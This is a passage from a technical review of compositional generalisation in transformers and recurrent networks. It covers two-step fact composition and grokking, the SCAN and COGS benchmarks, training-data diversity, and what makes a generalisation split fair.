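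Ali's result and the 99% that Ramesh and colleagues report for substitutions combined with reorderings both conflict with the general conclusion of Pruthi and colleagues. In both cases, direct models got new functions right that had no exact equivalent in training, so a direct model doesn't need such equivalents to succeed on held-out chains. The measurements themselves don't conflict, because the tasks differ in more than the training recipe. For chains of two, Pruthi and colleagues trained on 24 pairs drawn from six functions, and each function was a table with 26 entries instead of 16. Their models also had to process six letters at once.

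It is also unclear whether Pruthi and colleagues' weight decay was too weak. As printed, Ali's update rule would by itself shrink the weights by only about 6% over a whole run. That seems too little to raise accuracy from 15% to 91%, so the actual strength may have been different, and we can't compare the two studies' settings. Training direct models on Pruthi and colleagues' random substitutions, with a range of initial weights and weight decays, would show whether their 0% result depends on the training recipe or on the task.

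## Two-step questions over invented facts

Answering "Who employs Ada's teacher?" takes two steps in a fixed order, as a chain of two functions does. But a chain reuses the same few functions, while each step of this question needs one particular fact out of the thousands a model may have stored. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a toy version of such questions in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They used random facts about made-up entities, so a model could learn about them only from its training data.

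### Head, bridge and tail

A fact joins two entities by a relation. For example, (Ada, teacher, Bo) means that Ada's teacher is Bo. A two-step question gives a head entity and two relations, and asks for the tail entity at the end of the chain. In "Ada, teacher, employer", the head is Ada. If Bo's employer is Cleo, Cleo is the tail and Bo is the bridge between the two facts. The question doesn't mention Bo, and a direct model has to output Cleo without first naming Bo.

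Training includes every single fact, in the form of questions like "Ada, teacher". It also includes some two-step questions, but both of their facts always come from one large group, the practised facts. The model learns the remaining, unpractised facts only as single facts. Suppose these are the facts that involve Bo:

- Practised: Ada's teacher is Bo. Dov's neighbour is Bo. Bo's employer is Cleo. Bo's cousin is Gus.
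- Unpractised: Hal's doctor is Bo. Bo's landlord is Ines.

They allow five kinds of two-step question:

| Use | Question | First fact | Second fact | Answer | Number of such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Dov, neighbour, employer | practised | practised | Cleo | 273,600 |
| First test | Ada, teacher, employer | practised | practised | Cleo | 448,400 |
| Mixed | Hal, doctor, employer | unpractised | practised | Cleo | 38,000 |
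| Mixed | Ada, teacher, landlord | practised | unpractised | Ines | 38,000 |
| Second test | Hal, doctor, landlord | unpractised | unpractised | Ines | 2,000 |

The numbers in the last column are based on the sizes in a replication, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts that lead to random other entities, for 40,000 facts in total, 5 per cent of them unpractised. Any fact can be followed by any of the 20 facts about its tail, so there are about 800,000 two-step questions. Each test set is a sample of up to 3,000 questions of one kind. Wang and colleagues had tested only the first and last kinds of unseen question, and the mixed kinds were tested later.

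### Familiar facts in unfamiliar roles

The first test pairs practised facts with each other. On average, each practised fact is the second step in 7.2 training questions, so with random sampling fewer than one in a thousand would never be a second step. This test therefore resembles the diagonal of the colour-and-shape grid, where only the pairing is new.

In the second test, the facts also appear in new roles. The model has learned that Bo's landlord is Ines, but it has never had to use this fact after working out for itself that the person in question is Bo. The position-wise shift of Pruthi and colleagues would be infinite here, because the test puts facts in positions where they never appeared in training. A model that stores each fact once and can look it up at any step passes both tests, but one that keeps a separate store for second steps can pass the first test and fail the second.

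As with the ReaSCAN split, more than one rule fits the training data, including a rule that works only for practised facts. But some networks pass the second test after training on the same kind of data, so the data are sufficient for a network with the right design.

### A long delay on one test, zero on the other

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer built like GPT-2, an early language model. After about 14,000 training steps, it got more than 99% of the training questions right, but its best score on the first test so far was 9.2%, which suggested that it had memorised the training questions. With further training, its score on the first test rose to almost 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as it had needed to fit the training data. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

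The score on the second test stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3.5 million steps with larger batches, so their model processed about 14 times as many examples, and it still scored near zero.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step training questions to practised facts. At a ratio of 18 instead of 7.2, the model scored 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data. At that ratio, training covers 684,000 of the 722,000 questions about practised facts, which leaves only 5% for testing. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not affect the delay in this way, and neither change helped on the second test.

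Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. A model that memorises has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers to two-step questions. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but combining facts takes less storage, and weight decay gradually pushes the model towards it. In line with this, stronger weight decay shortened the delay. The explanation assumes that the model needs two copies of a fact, and this need is also why it fails the second test.

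### The two-step circuit

After the delay, the model answers "Ada, teacher, employer" as follows:

1. At the position of "teacher", the lower layers look up Ada's teacher. By layer 5, the hidden activations there represent Bo.
2. At the position of "employer", the lower layers keep the relation for later use.
3. The upper layers bring Bo to the position of "employer" and look up Bo's employer. The result is Cleo.

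To find this circuit, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced one symbol in a question so that the answer changed, then copied activations from the altered question into the model's run on the original. They measured how much the model depends on those activations by the share of 300 questions in which patching changed its answer. They also used the logit lens, which feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the output layer to see which symbol they would produce.

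When the model had just fitted its training data, the layer 5 activations for the bridge had very little effect on the answer. Their effect grew greatly during the delay, although the logit lens could read the bridge from them the whole time. So the model at first computed that Ada's teacher was Bo, but mostly relied on a memorized answer to the whole question.

The circuit also explains the failure on the second test. For the single question "Bo, landlord", the lower layers can look up Ines immediately because Bo is in the question. In "Hal, doctor, landlord", Bo becomes available only in the middle of the network, after the lower layers, which store the fact about Bo's landlord, have already run. The upper layers would need their own copy of the fact, but nothing in training made the model store one there, because this fact was never the second step of a training question. Wang and colleagues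 checked that the model represents Bo and the second relation correctly in such questions, so it lacks only the copy of the fact in the upper layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention in the top three layers. Accuracy on single facts fell only slightly when the relation's position could not attend to the entity's position. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the second relation's position could not attend to the position holding the bridge. The upper layers are therefore essential for the second step but hardly needed to look up a single fact.

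In a further experiment, they trained the upper layers directly on the unpractised facts, giving them the activations that the entity and the relation have midway through a two-step question. This substantially raised the scores on questions with an unpractised second fact, although the training included no new two-step questions. I find this the most convincing evidence for the account, because supplying the supposedly missing copy largely removes the failure.

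In a second task from Wang and colleagues, the model learns the ages and other attributes of entities and must determine which of two is younger. This also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at the same time. The same kind of transformer succeeded on this task even with facts it had never used in a comparison during training.

### An unpractised fact works as the first step

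Because both facts in the second test are unpractised, a score of zero doesn't show which of them causes the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added the two mixed kinds of question to find out. The model first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer those in the first test. Much later, it learned to answer questions like "Hal, doctor, employer", where only the first fact is unpractised. It never learned to answer questions with an unpractised second fact.

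The order of the symbols explains much of this difference. The model reads from left to right, so at the position of "doctor" it computes the same activations for "Hal, doctor" as for "Hal, doctor, employer". When it learns the single fact, it also learns the first step of every two-step question that begins this way. The second step doesn't overlap with a single fact in this way.

The shared beginning is not enough, since the upper layers also have to recognise the bridge. Ye and colleagues found that the activations for Bo at first differed quite a bit depending on which fact led to him. The activations from practised facts became similar to each other as the score on the first test rose. Those from unpractised facts became similar to these later, just as the model began to answer the mixed questions. The model reached this last stage when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50%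 or 30% were.

Ye and colleagues tested the role of the bridge with a more specific kind of patching. They copied the middle-layer activations for the bridge from one question into another, and counted a success only if the model gave the answer that the new bridge should produce. For example, if Bo's activations go into a question about somebody else's employer, the answer should be Cleo. This worked mainly at the position of the first relation in the middle layers, and hardly ever before the model had begun to generalise. Here too, the bridge was readable with the logit lens before the model used it. While the model was still memorising, this was true for 92% of the practised facts.

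A model can learn a fact and use it as a first step, yet fail to use it as a second step. The clearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who removed some practised facts from the second position in all training questions but kept them as single facts and as first steps. The model then failed on test questions that needed these facts as second steps, and its other scores did not change.

They call the success with unpractised first facts "illusory" because it depends on the shared beginning and on help from the practised facts. That seems too harsh to me, since the model does answer new questions correctly by reusing a fact it learned only in isolation. But the result doesn't show that the model can generally use any stored fact at any step.

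### What a pooled score would hide

A single average would hide the differences between these kinds of question, as it would for the position and rotation scores of Sethi and colleagues. The standard transformer of Zhang and colleagues correctly answered every question in the first test, more than 80% of those in which only the first fact was unpractised, and almost none of the other two kinds. Its accuracy across the four test sets pooled together would be about 49%.

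A random sample of all the unseen two-step questions would be worse still. About 85% of these questions combine two practised facts, because unpractised facts are rare. The same model would average about 91% on such a sample, and few readers would suspect that it fails every question whose second fact is unpractised.

### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, one solution is to let them use the lower layers' copy. Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, and the model began to learn the second test, though much more slowly than the first. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied such looped transformers more closely, with the same 40,000 facts and a ratio of about 7. A four-layer network failed the second test when it ran its layers once, but made clear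 progress when it ran them twice. When it ran them four times, it learned the second test in about 2,000 passes over the training data, compared with 7,000 when it ran them twice. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, found the bridge but failed at the second step.

Looping works only if the second pass can treat the bridge like an entity named in the question. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the activations for the two were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.81 in their looped model and about 0 in the standard one. They report scores of about 60% and 84% for looped models on questions with two unpractised facts. The gap may be due to different numbers of layers, since deeper looped models did better.

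In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the long wait is necessary. They also used a model with shared layers, at a ratio of 18. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps, found the bridge in the second test's questions after another 200,000, and gave stable answers only after a million. They then changed the training data so that each unpractised fact in the test also appeared in training questions, paired with a practised fact and in the same position as in the test. With this data, the model reached the same kind of solution within 300,000 steps.

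This saves a lot of computation, but it also turns the second test into a version of the first, because the model has now practised the facts and only their pairing is new. The result therefore doesn't overturn the 2024 failure, which involved standard transformers and facts they had not practised at all.

When He and colleagues added practice only for the second position, the model's scores still rose after a delay, but the logit lens no longer found the correct bridge. They call this "fake" grokking. I wouldn't rely on the logit lens result alone, because in one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the bridge became harder to read while the model got better at two-step questions. A model can therefore use a bridge that isn't readable. But there is other evidence that these models differ. After further training on 2,000 entirely new facts, they could not combine the new facts with old ones.

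The models that did show the expected circuit could use a new fact as the first step as soon as they had learned it. They could not yet use it as the second step, even though they had found the right bridge. Sharing the layers therefore makes it possible to use one stored fact in both steps, but using a new fact in the second step took either another long period of training or more two-step questions about the new facts.

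### Showing facts in the second position

To test whether a standard transformer could pass without sharing its layers, Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data. They presented each individual fact both in the usual form, "Bo, landlord", and with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Bo, landlord". The placeholder moves "landlord" to the position of the second relation in a two-step question, and Bo to the position where the model would form the bridge. The unpractised facts still never appeared in a two-step question.

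On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered the whole second test correctly. With the original training data, it scored near zero. Three further experiments show what the improvement depends on:

| Change to the new training data | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Only unpractised facts get the placeholder form | succeeds | fails |
| All practised but only some unpractised facts get it | succeeds | partly succeeds |
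| No two-step questions in training | fails | fails |

The first row shows that putting an unpractised fact in the right position isn't enough unless the practised facts also appear in the same form. The shared form presumably lets the model connect the placeholder questions with the second step it has learned for two-step questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest the same explanation, but they did not trace the circuit in their trained model, so it is unclear whether the upper layers now store a second copy of the unpractised facts or the model has found some other solution.

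This is the only one of the three recent studies in which a standard transformer passes the second test, and it weakens any claim that the architecture makes success impossible. It is consistent with the original result, which covered only facts learned in one form. The evidence is limited in size, since a graph with 4,000 facts has only about 200 questions with two unpractised facts. On the original graph with 2,000 entities, the score on the second test rose but was still incomplete when training ended, and giving the placeholder form to only some of the unpractised facts did not help.

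### Training on every word, and when to stop

The experiments so far trained the model only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word, including words that nobody could know in advance. After "Ada's teacher's", for example, the next word could be any of Bo's relations. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests whether this matters. It uses two separate graphs with 500 entities each and the same 50 relations. Training covered all the single facts in both graphs, but two-step sentences in only the first. No entity in the second graph therefore serves as a bridge during training. This makes the test stricter than the original design, where Bo can be the bridge in some training questions even if his landlord is never the answer.

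A standard transformer and two looped ones scored at most 1.2% on the second graph, however they were trained. These scores are weak evidence about unpractised facts, because the same models stayed below 32% on new questions about the first graph. The models had only two training questions for each practised fact, compared with about seven in the earlier experiments, and doubling the number did not help. Training also ended after 120,000 steps, but that length isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues', because they used smaller steps.

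Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge back into the list of numbers that normally represents that entity as an input, and feeds that list to the second pass. Trained only on answers, two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% on the second graph and stayed there. When Zhang and Chen instead fed the bridge to the second pass as raw activations, the first pass still predicted the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time, but the second pass couldn't use it in that form, and the score was about 2%.

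When training covered every word, the best version instead rose to an average peak of 78% on the second graph and then fell to 49%, with final scores between 14% and 86% over six random seeds. It still recalled all the single facts, and in most runs it still found the right bridge for nearly every question. Supplying the correct bridge raised the final scores by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second step. The cause is still unclear. The decline remained when Zhang and Chen replaced the unpredictable next words with equal probabilities over all the possible ones, but it disappeared when they also limited training on the two-step sentences to the answer.

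The study thus does not overturn the standard transformer's failure, but it shows that a model that passes a test with unpractised facts may later fail it again, while its score on practised facts stays high. This makes it hard to choose when to stop training. Wang and colleagues would have reported 9.2% on the first test if they had stopped as soon as the training data were fitted. Another version of Baton scored 69% at its peak but only 12% at the end. Showing the whole curve for each seed is safest. If a single score is needed, the tester can choose the stopping point on one half of the questions and report the score on the other, as Zhang and Chen did for some of their results. Choosing the peak on the test questions themselves would inflate the score.

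### Answers that the relation gives away

A two-step question can also be too easy because the second relation alone narrows down the answer. If that relation were "blood type", with eight possible values, a random guess would be right one time in eight without using the head or the bridge. In the graph with 2,000 entities, each relation occurs in about 200 facts with random tails, so guessing a common tail of the right relation succeeds only about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured 9.2% before the delay, which is low but well above the rate from guessing. Zhang and Chen's 1.2% is about what guessing would give, since each relation occurs in about 100 facts per graph.

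Someone who knows how the second test was built could guess correctly more often. Only about ten unpractised facts share each relation, so a guess among their tails would be right about 10% of the time. A standard model has no obvious way to learn which facts are unpractised, but training data that treat them differently could reveal it. A score of 10% on such a test should therefore not count as a first sign of recombination.

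The problem is greatest when every question has the same second relation, because each bridge then has only one possible answer and the model can ignore the second relation. Venuto and Venuto describe an earlier method by Lin and colleagues that was tested this way. It trained a model to map each bridge entity to itself, and the model answered two-step questions correctly without having trained on any. Lin and colleagues attributed this to a direct shortcut from the start of the question to the answer. When Venuto and Venuto tried a similar method with 20 relations in both positions, it scored zero on both tests. Their setup differed in other ways, so this was not an exact replication, but a test with a single second relation can't show that a model selects the right fact about the bridge.

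## SCAN and COGS: new uses of words and phrases

Standard transformers mostly failed to use a fact as the second step in answering a question if they had never used it that way in training. SCAN and COGS, two widely used benchmarks, test the same kind of transfer with language. In training, a network may see a verb only as a one-word command, or a kind of phrase only as part of an object. It is then tested on sentences that use the verb or phrase in other positions. Early networks did so badly that many researchers blamed their design. Later work traced much of the failure to the training procedure and to a lack of variety in the training sentences.

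### Commands and actions

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the sequences use six actions. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, and "around left" repeats a left turn and the action four times. "And" or "after" can join two commands.

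| Split | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | "jump" → JUMP, and "walk twice" → WALK WALK | "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP |
| Length | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right twice" (22 actions) | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" (25 actions) |

In the "jump" split, the training set includes "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for the other verbs. In the length split, the training set includes every command that takes up to 22 actions, and the test set consists of the 3,920 commands that take more.

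Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network. The best scores were 99.8% on a random split, 20.8% on the length split and 1.2% on the "jump" split. The high score on the random split is weak evidence that a network can handle new combinations. Even when only 2% of the commands were used for training, every test command without "and" or "after" also appeared in the training set, alone or as half of a longer command. Many commands with "and" or "after" also had an exact equivalent, since "walk after run" means the same as "run and walk".

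The networks did much better when Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead of "jump", with a best score of 90.3%. The action for turning left occurred in many other training outputs, such as the one for "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it in longer sequences. The jump action occurred only in the output for the single word "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", with a highest similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The highest for "jump" was 0.15. Lake and Baroni conceded that training might not give a network enough evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. After they added 32 longer commands with "jump" to the training data, the network got 88.4% of the remaining ones right.

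### Sentences and logical forms

COGS is closer to ordinary English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, trained networks to translate sentences into logical forms, which list who did what to whom. Training had 24,155 examples, and the test covered 21 kinds of new use with 1,000 sentences each. In one of them, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in the test:

| | Sentence | Nouns | Agent | Theme |
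|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | `hedgehog(x_1)`, `*cake(x_4)` | `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog. | `*baby(x_1)`, `*hedgehog(x_4)` | `like.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `like.theme(x_2, x_4)` |

The last three columns show the parts of the logical form, which the network outputs as a single line. The number after each x is the word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. The agent is whoever or whatever performs the action, the theme is what the action affects, and an asterisk stands for "the".

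Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation, because a known word takes a new role in a sentence structure that training already contains. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes it as learning to fill fixed templates. In structural generalisation, a known type of phrase takes a new role. For example, training contains "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the phrase with "on" belongs to the object. The test contains "The cake on the table burned", where it belongs to the subject. This is harder to solve with a template, because no training sentence has such a phrase before the verb.

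On new sentences of the trained kinds, the networks scored 96% to 99%. On the new uses, a transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks 32% and 16%. The transformer's scores varied widely from one kind of new use to another. In most of the lexical cases, the word appears in only one training sentence, and the last column gives the scores when Kim and Linzen raised this to 100.

| New use | One training sentence | 100 training sentences |
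|---|---|---|
| Noun known as object, now subject | 87% | 86% |
| Noun known as subject, now object | 31% | 86% |
| Noun known only as a single word, now subject | 17% | 83% |
| Active verb, now passive | 99% | 99% |
| Phrase with "on" or "in", known in objects, now in subjects | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0% | 0% |

The extra sentences used the word only in its old role, yet they raised two of these scores by more than 50 points. Much of the lexical failure therefore came from how rarely the network had seen the word. Kim and Linzen added no sentences for the structural cases, which don't depend on any particular word.

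### When to stop training

Kim and Linzen checked the loss every 500 steps on new sentences of the trained kinds, and stopped training after five checks without improvement. This early stopping is common practice, but it ignores how well the model handles new uses. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned it off in the original program, and the transformer's average accuracy on the new uses rose from 35% to 65%. With a few other changes, such as a fixed learning rate and a different scaling of the numbers that encode words and positions, it reached 81%.

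They could not have chosen these settings from in-distribution scores. Three ways of scaling the numbers all gave 100% on new sentences of the trained kinds, but between 62% and 80% on the new uses. The researchers had to look at the test scores to see the difference, so the 81% may be slightly too high. They recommend a separate validation set of new uses for future benchmarks, with an even harder set for the final test. They also advise choosing checkpoints by accuracy, because the test loss on COGS rose while accuracy was still improving. The network was making fewer errors, but those that remained added much more to the loss.

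The random seed mattered as much as the stopping point. Changing it from 1 to 2 in the original program reduced accuracy to 2.5%, and the type of graphics processor also affected the result. In Kim and Linzen's runs, the standard deviation over five seeds was 6 to 8 points, but it was 26 points for a larger transformer that averaged 20%. With the improved settings of Csordás and colleagues, results were stable to within about a point.

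A score of 81% doesn't show whether a model can generalise structurally. Only three of the 21 kinds of new use are structural, so a model that fails all three can still score up to 18/21, or 86%. The gain probably came almost entirely from the lexical cases. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites a similar split in earlier work, where models scored close to 90% on the lexical cases and close to zero on the structural ones.

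### Knowing where the output ends

A network that writes its output one symbol at a time decides when to stop by producing a special end marker. On SCAN's length split, it can produce the right actions and still fail because it stops too soon. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated these two abilities by training some networks with the end marker and some without, then cutting every output at the best place.

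| Network and longest training output | Decides where to end | Trained with end marker, cut at the best place | Trained without end marker, cut at the best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| Recurrent, 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer, 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |

The transformer scored zero largely because it ended its output in the wrong place. For the recurrent network trained on up to 22 actions, cutting the output at the right place hardly helped, but leaving the end marker out of training helped a great deal. When the network was trained with the marker, its hidden activations stayed in one region once the marker became the most likely next symbol, and the network repeated itself or produced unrelated actions. However, a network trained without the marker can't be used by itself, because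 someone has to tell it where to stop. Leaving out the marker gave no consistent benefit on German-to-English translation.

Newman and colleagues also explain why the original length split is so hard. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, which is too long for the training set, so a network never sees "around" combined with "thrice" in training. About 80% of the test commands contain this combination. The split therefore tests a new combination of words as well as a new length, and a network that handled everything else would score about 20%.

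Csordás and colleagues obtained exactly this score with transformers that encode the distance between two symbols instead of their absolute positions. These networks also predicted where each output should end. When training included outputs of up to 26 actions, which added some examples of the missing pattern, the version that reuses the same weights in every layer scored 100%. Length itself was therefore no longer an obstacle, and most of the errors made without those examples came from the untrained combination.

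In COGS, the networks trained on sentences with up to 2 levels of nesting and were tested on 3 to 12. In 90.3% of the errors, they ended the output too early. Longer sentences may also require variable numbers that never occur in training, so the networks haven't learned to write them. These numbers don't explain all the errors, because only 0.5% of the wrong outputs had nothing but the numbers wrong.

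### Adding verbs

Models can do much better on SCAN's "jump" test when the training data includes more verbs. The original training set has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that follow the same rules. The new training set was no larger than the original, and "jump" still appeared only by itself. With enough added verbs, ordinary transformers and recurrent networks became almost perfect on the unchanged test. About 2,000 training examples could be enough, less than a fifth of the original number.

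Each new verb had to appear in several longer commands. When most of the verbs appeared in only one, the networks failed again. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones when there were few verbs, although networks of every size were nearly perfect on a random split.

As Patel and colleagues added verbs, the list of numbers that represents "jump" in the network moved closer to those of the other verbs. That alone is weak evidence about the cause, but another experiment strengthens it. They trained a transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on "jump" when all its weights could change in the second stage, but almost perfectly when only the word representations and the output layer could change. The frozen weights already contained the rules for "twice" and "around", so the network only had to learn to treat "jump" as a verb.

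*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) warns against reading too much into success on SCAN. In Moisio and colleagues' summary of its argument, the actions in a SCAN output depend very little on each other, unlike the words in a natural sentence, so a simple model can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way.

### The numbering in COGS

The structural cases needed a different explanation, since longer training had not solved them. *ReCOGS* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, attributes much of the difficulty to the way COGS writes its logical forms. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is numbered 3. In "The cake on the table burned", it is numbered 1, and the output must begin by describing the phrase "on the table". During training, the network never links a phrase like this to the number 1 or writes it first. A network that has learned these patterns will fail even if it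 correctly represents that the cake is on the table.

Wu and colleagues tested this by adding filler words and moving phrases to the front of sentences, which varied the numbers and the order. Accuracy on phrases in subjects rose from 0% to 20.5%. They also added participle phrases, as in "a man painting the spaceship", to both subjects and objects, and accuracy was 24.7%. When these phrases had the same label in the logical form as phrases with "on" or "in", accuracy reached 82.7%. Sharing the label makes the test much easier, because the network can treat "painting" as a preposition, and training then includes the tested type of phrase in subjects.

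Moisio and colleagues checked whether the numbers and the order could explain the gain from participles with their own label. If so, adding participles to subjects alone should help just as much, because participles supply the missing numbers and order only in subjects. But accuracy was 32.0% with participles in both places and 0.2% with participles in subjects alone. The network apparently had to be trained on participle phrases in the same position as phrases with "on" to learn that they are all noun phrases and can replace each other.

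Output order can still matter elsewhere. In SLOG, an extension of COGS that focuses on structural generalisation, one test question is "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" The logical form uses a question mark for the unknown person. Models trained with the usual order wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of their answers, because they also put one in the jacket's place. In every training question, the question mark had filled the first role whose noun had not yet appeared. Like the transformer on the unfair ReaSCAN split, these models had learned a rule that fits all the training data but fails on the test. When Moisio and colleagues changed the order so that the jacket came before the roles, the share of answers with more than one question mark fell to 18.1%.

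### More kinds of noun phrase

Patel and colleagues had made a new verb easier for models by adding other verbs to the training data. Moisio and colleagues proposed that the same approach works for phrases. They define type diversity as the number of ways a given type of expression is built in the training data. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase, as in "a cat", "Alice" and "a cat on a mat". This could explain why models find new uses of nouns easier than new uses of phrases.

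To test this, they added other kinds of noun phrase step by step but never put a phrase with "on", "in" or "beside" in a subject. They used a slightly different logical form and accepted its statements in any order. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it and shows an average over 12 seeds.

| Training data | Accuracy on phrases in subjects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
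| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Participles in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participles in objects too | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The additions also made the training set 60% larger. As a control, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original set by the same amount, using the same sentence patterns with different words. Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so more text of the same kind did not help. The verb tenses are a second control, because they add variety without adding a new kind of noun phrase. They raised accuracy by four points, which is well within the variation between seeds.

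That spread is a reason to interpret single steps cautiously. With relative clauses, a typical run could have scored 40% or 70%, so a researcher who ran only one seed might have drawn very different conclusions depending on the seed. Even the average over 12 seeds has a standard error of about five points. The jump from 26.0% to 55.4% is far too large to be chance, but the nine-point difference from adjectives is less certain.

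The last step is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because artificial phrases such as "the dog a2 a deck" are built exactly like "the dog on a deck". An invented word replaces the preposition, and the logical form differs only in the label. The step shows that accuracy can keep rising, but natural English phrases raised it only to about 73%.

On SLOG, adding participles, adjectives, plurals and tenses, together with changes to the logical form, raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one kind of nesting rose from almost zero to about 80%. For relative clauses in subjects, adding the new noun phrases raised accuracy only from 0% to 1.8%. Lack of variety in noun phrases is therefore a major cause of the earlier failures, but not the only one.

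### 120 versions of SCAN

COGS does not allow a clean comparison between words and phrases, because there are so many more nouns than kinds of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues therefore built 120 versions of the SCAN training data and trained 14 transformers on each, with different seeds. They varied three types of expression independently:

| Type | Held-out example | Number of added members |
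|---|---|---|
| Verb | "jump" | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Verb phrase pattern | "opposite", as in "walk opposite right" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Pattern that reorders three verb phrases | second, third, first | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

Training contained each held-out example once, in its simplest form, and the test used it in longer commands. The training sets were about equally long, apart from the one with no additions. For all three types, accuracy rose from between 0% and about 3% when training included few other members of the type to between 60% and 90% when it included many. Accuracy was not clearly higher for words than for patterns.

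Adding members of another type had mixed effects. Adding 90 verb phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 extra verbs. The amount of training data was fixed, so adding patterns meant that each verb and pattern appeared in fewer examples. Most of the other effects between types were too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

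The equal results for words and patterns are convincing within SCAN, but they don't show whether the same is true in English. Every pattern in these datasets has its own signal word, such as "opposite", so learning a new pattern is much like learning a new word with a longer output. A phrase like "the cake on the table" has no such word to show that it can be a subject. The experiments do show that researchers can't attribute a gap between words and phrases to the transformer until they have trained it on comparably varied examples of both.

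### What makes a split fair

Another possible defence of the networks is that the original structural test was unfair. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) define fairness through a simple baseline learner. The learner receives the tree that shows how an expression is put together and the correct value at every point of the tree. For each point, it stores which inputs gave which output in a lookup table, and it can combine these single steps on a new expression. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right.

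A sufficient condition is that training shows every step with every input it can receive. If $D$ is the training set, $a$ a point in the tree where parts combine, and $I_a$ the set of possible inputs there, then

$$\text{for every } a \text{ and every } i \in I_a, \text{ some example in } D \text{ gives } a \text{ the input } i .$$

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight logical sentences. Each has a truth value on the left, an arrow meaning "if … then", and on the right another truth value with either "not" or a "keep" operator that changes nothing. Four sentences are enough for training:

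| Training sentence | Right side becomes | Input to the arrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true → keep false | false | true, false | false |
| true → not false | true | true, true | true |
| false → not true | false | false, false | true |
| false → keep true | true | false, true | true |

The sentence "true → not true" is new. The learner looks up "not true" in the third row and gets "false", then looks up "true, false" in the first row and gets the right answer, "false". The other three new sentences work in the same way. A fair task can still be hard for a neural network. On a larger fair task with English-like sentences, standard networks failed to generalise as required, and only networks designed for the task did well.

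The definition can be applied to the step in COGS that joins a subject to a verb phrase. Moisio and colleagues treat the input to this step as the form of the logical expression, with the particular nouns left blank. "The hedgehog" then has the same form as any other simple noun phrase, so its new uses are fair. "The cake on the table" has a longer form that this step never receives in training, so the baseline learner has nothing stored for it and the test is unfair. The result depends on leaving the nouns blank, because if the input included them, the learner would need every pair of a subject and a verb phrase, and even most ordinary test sentences would be unfair.

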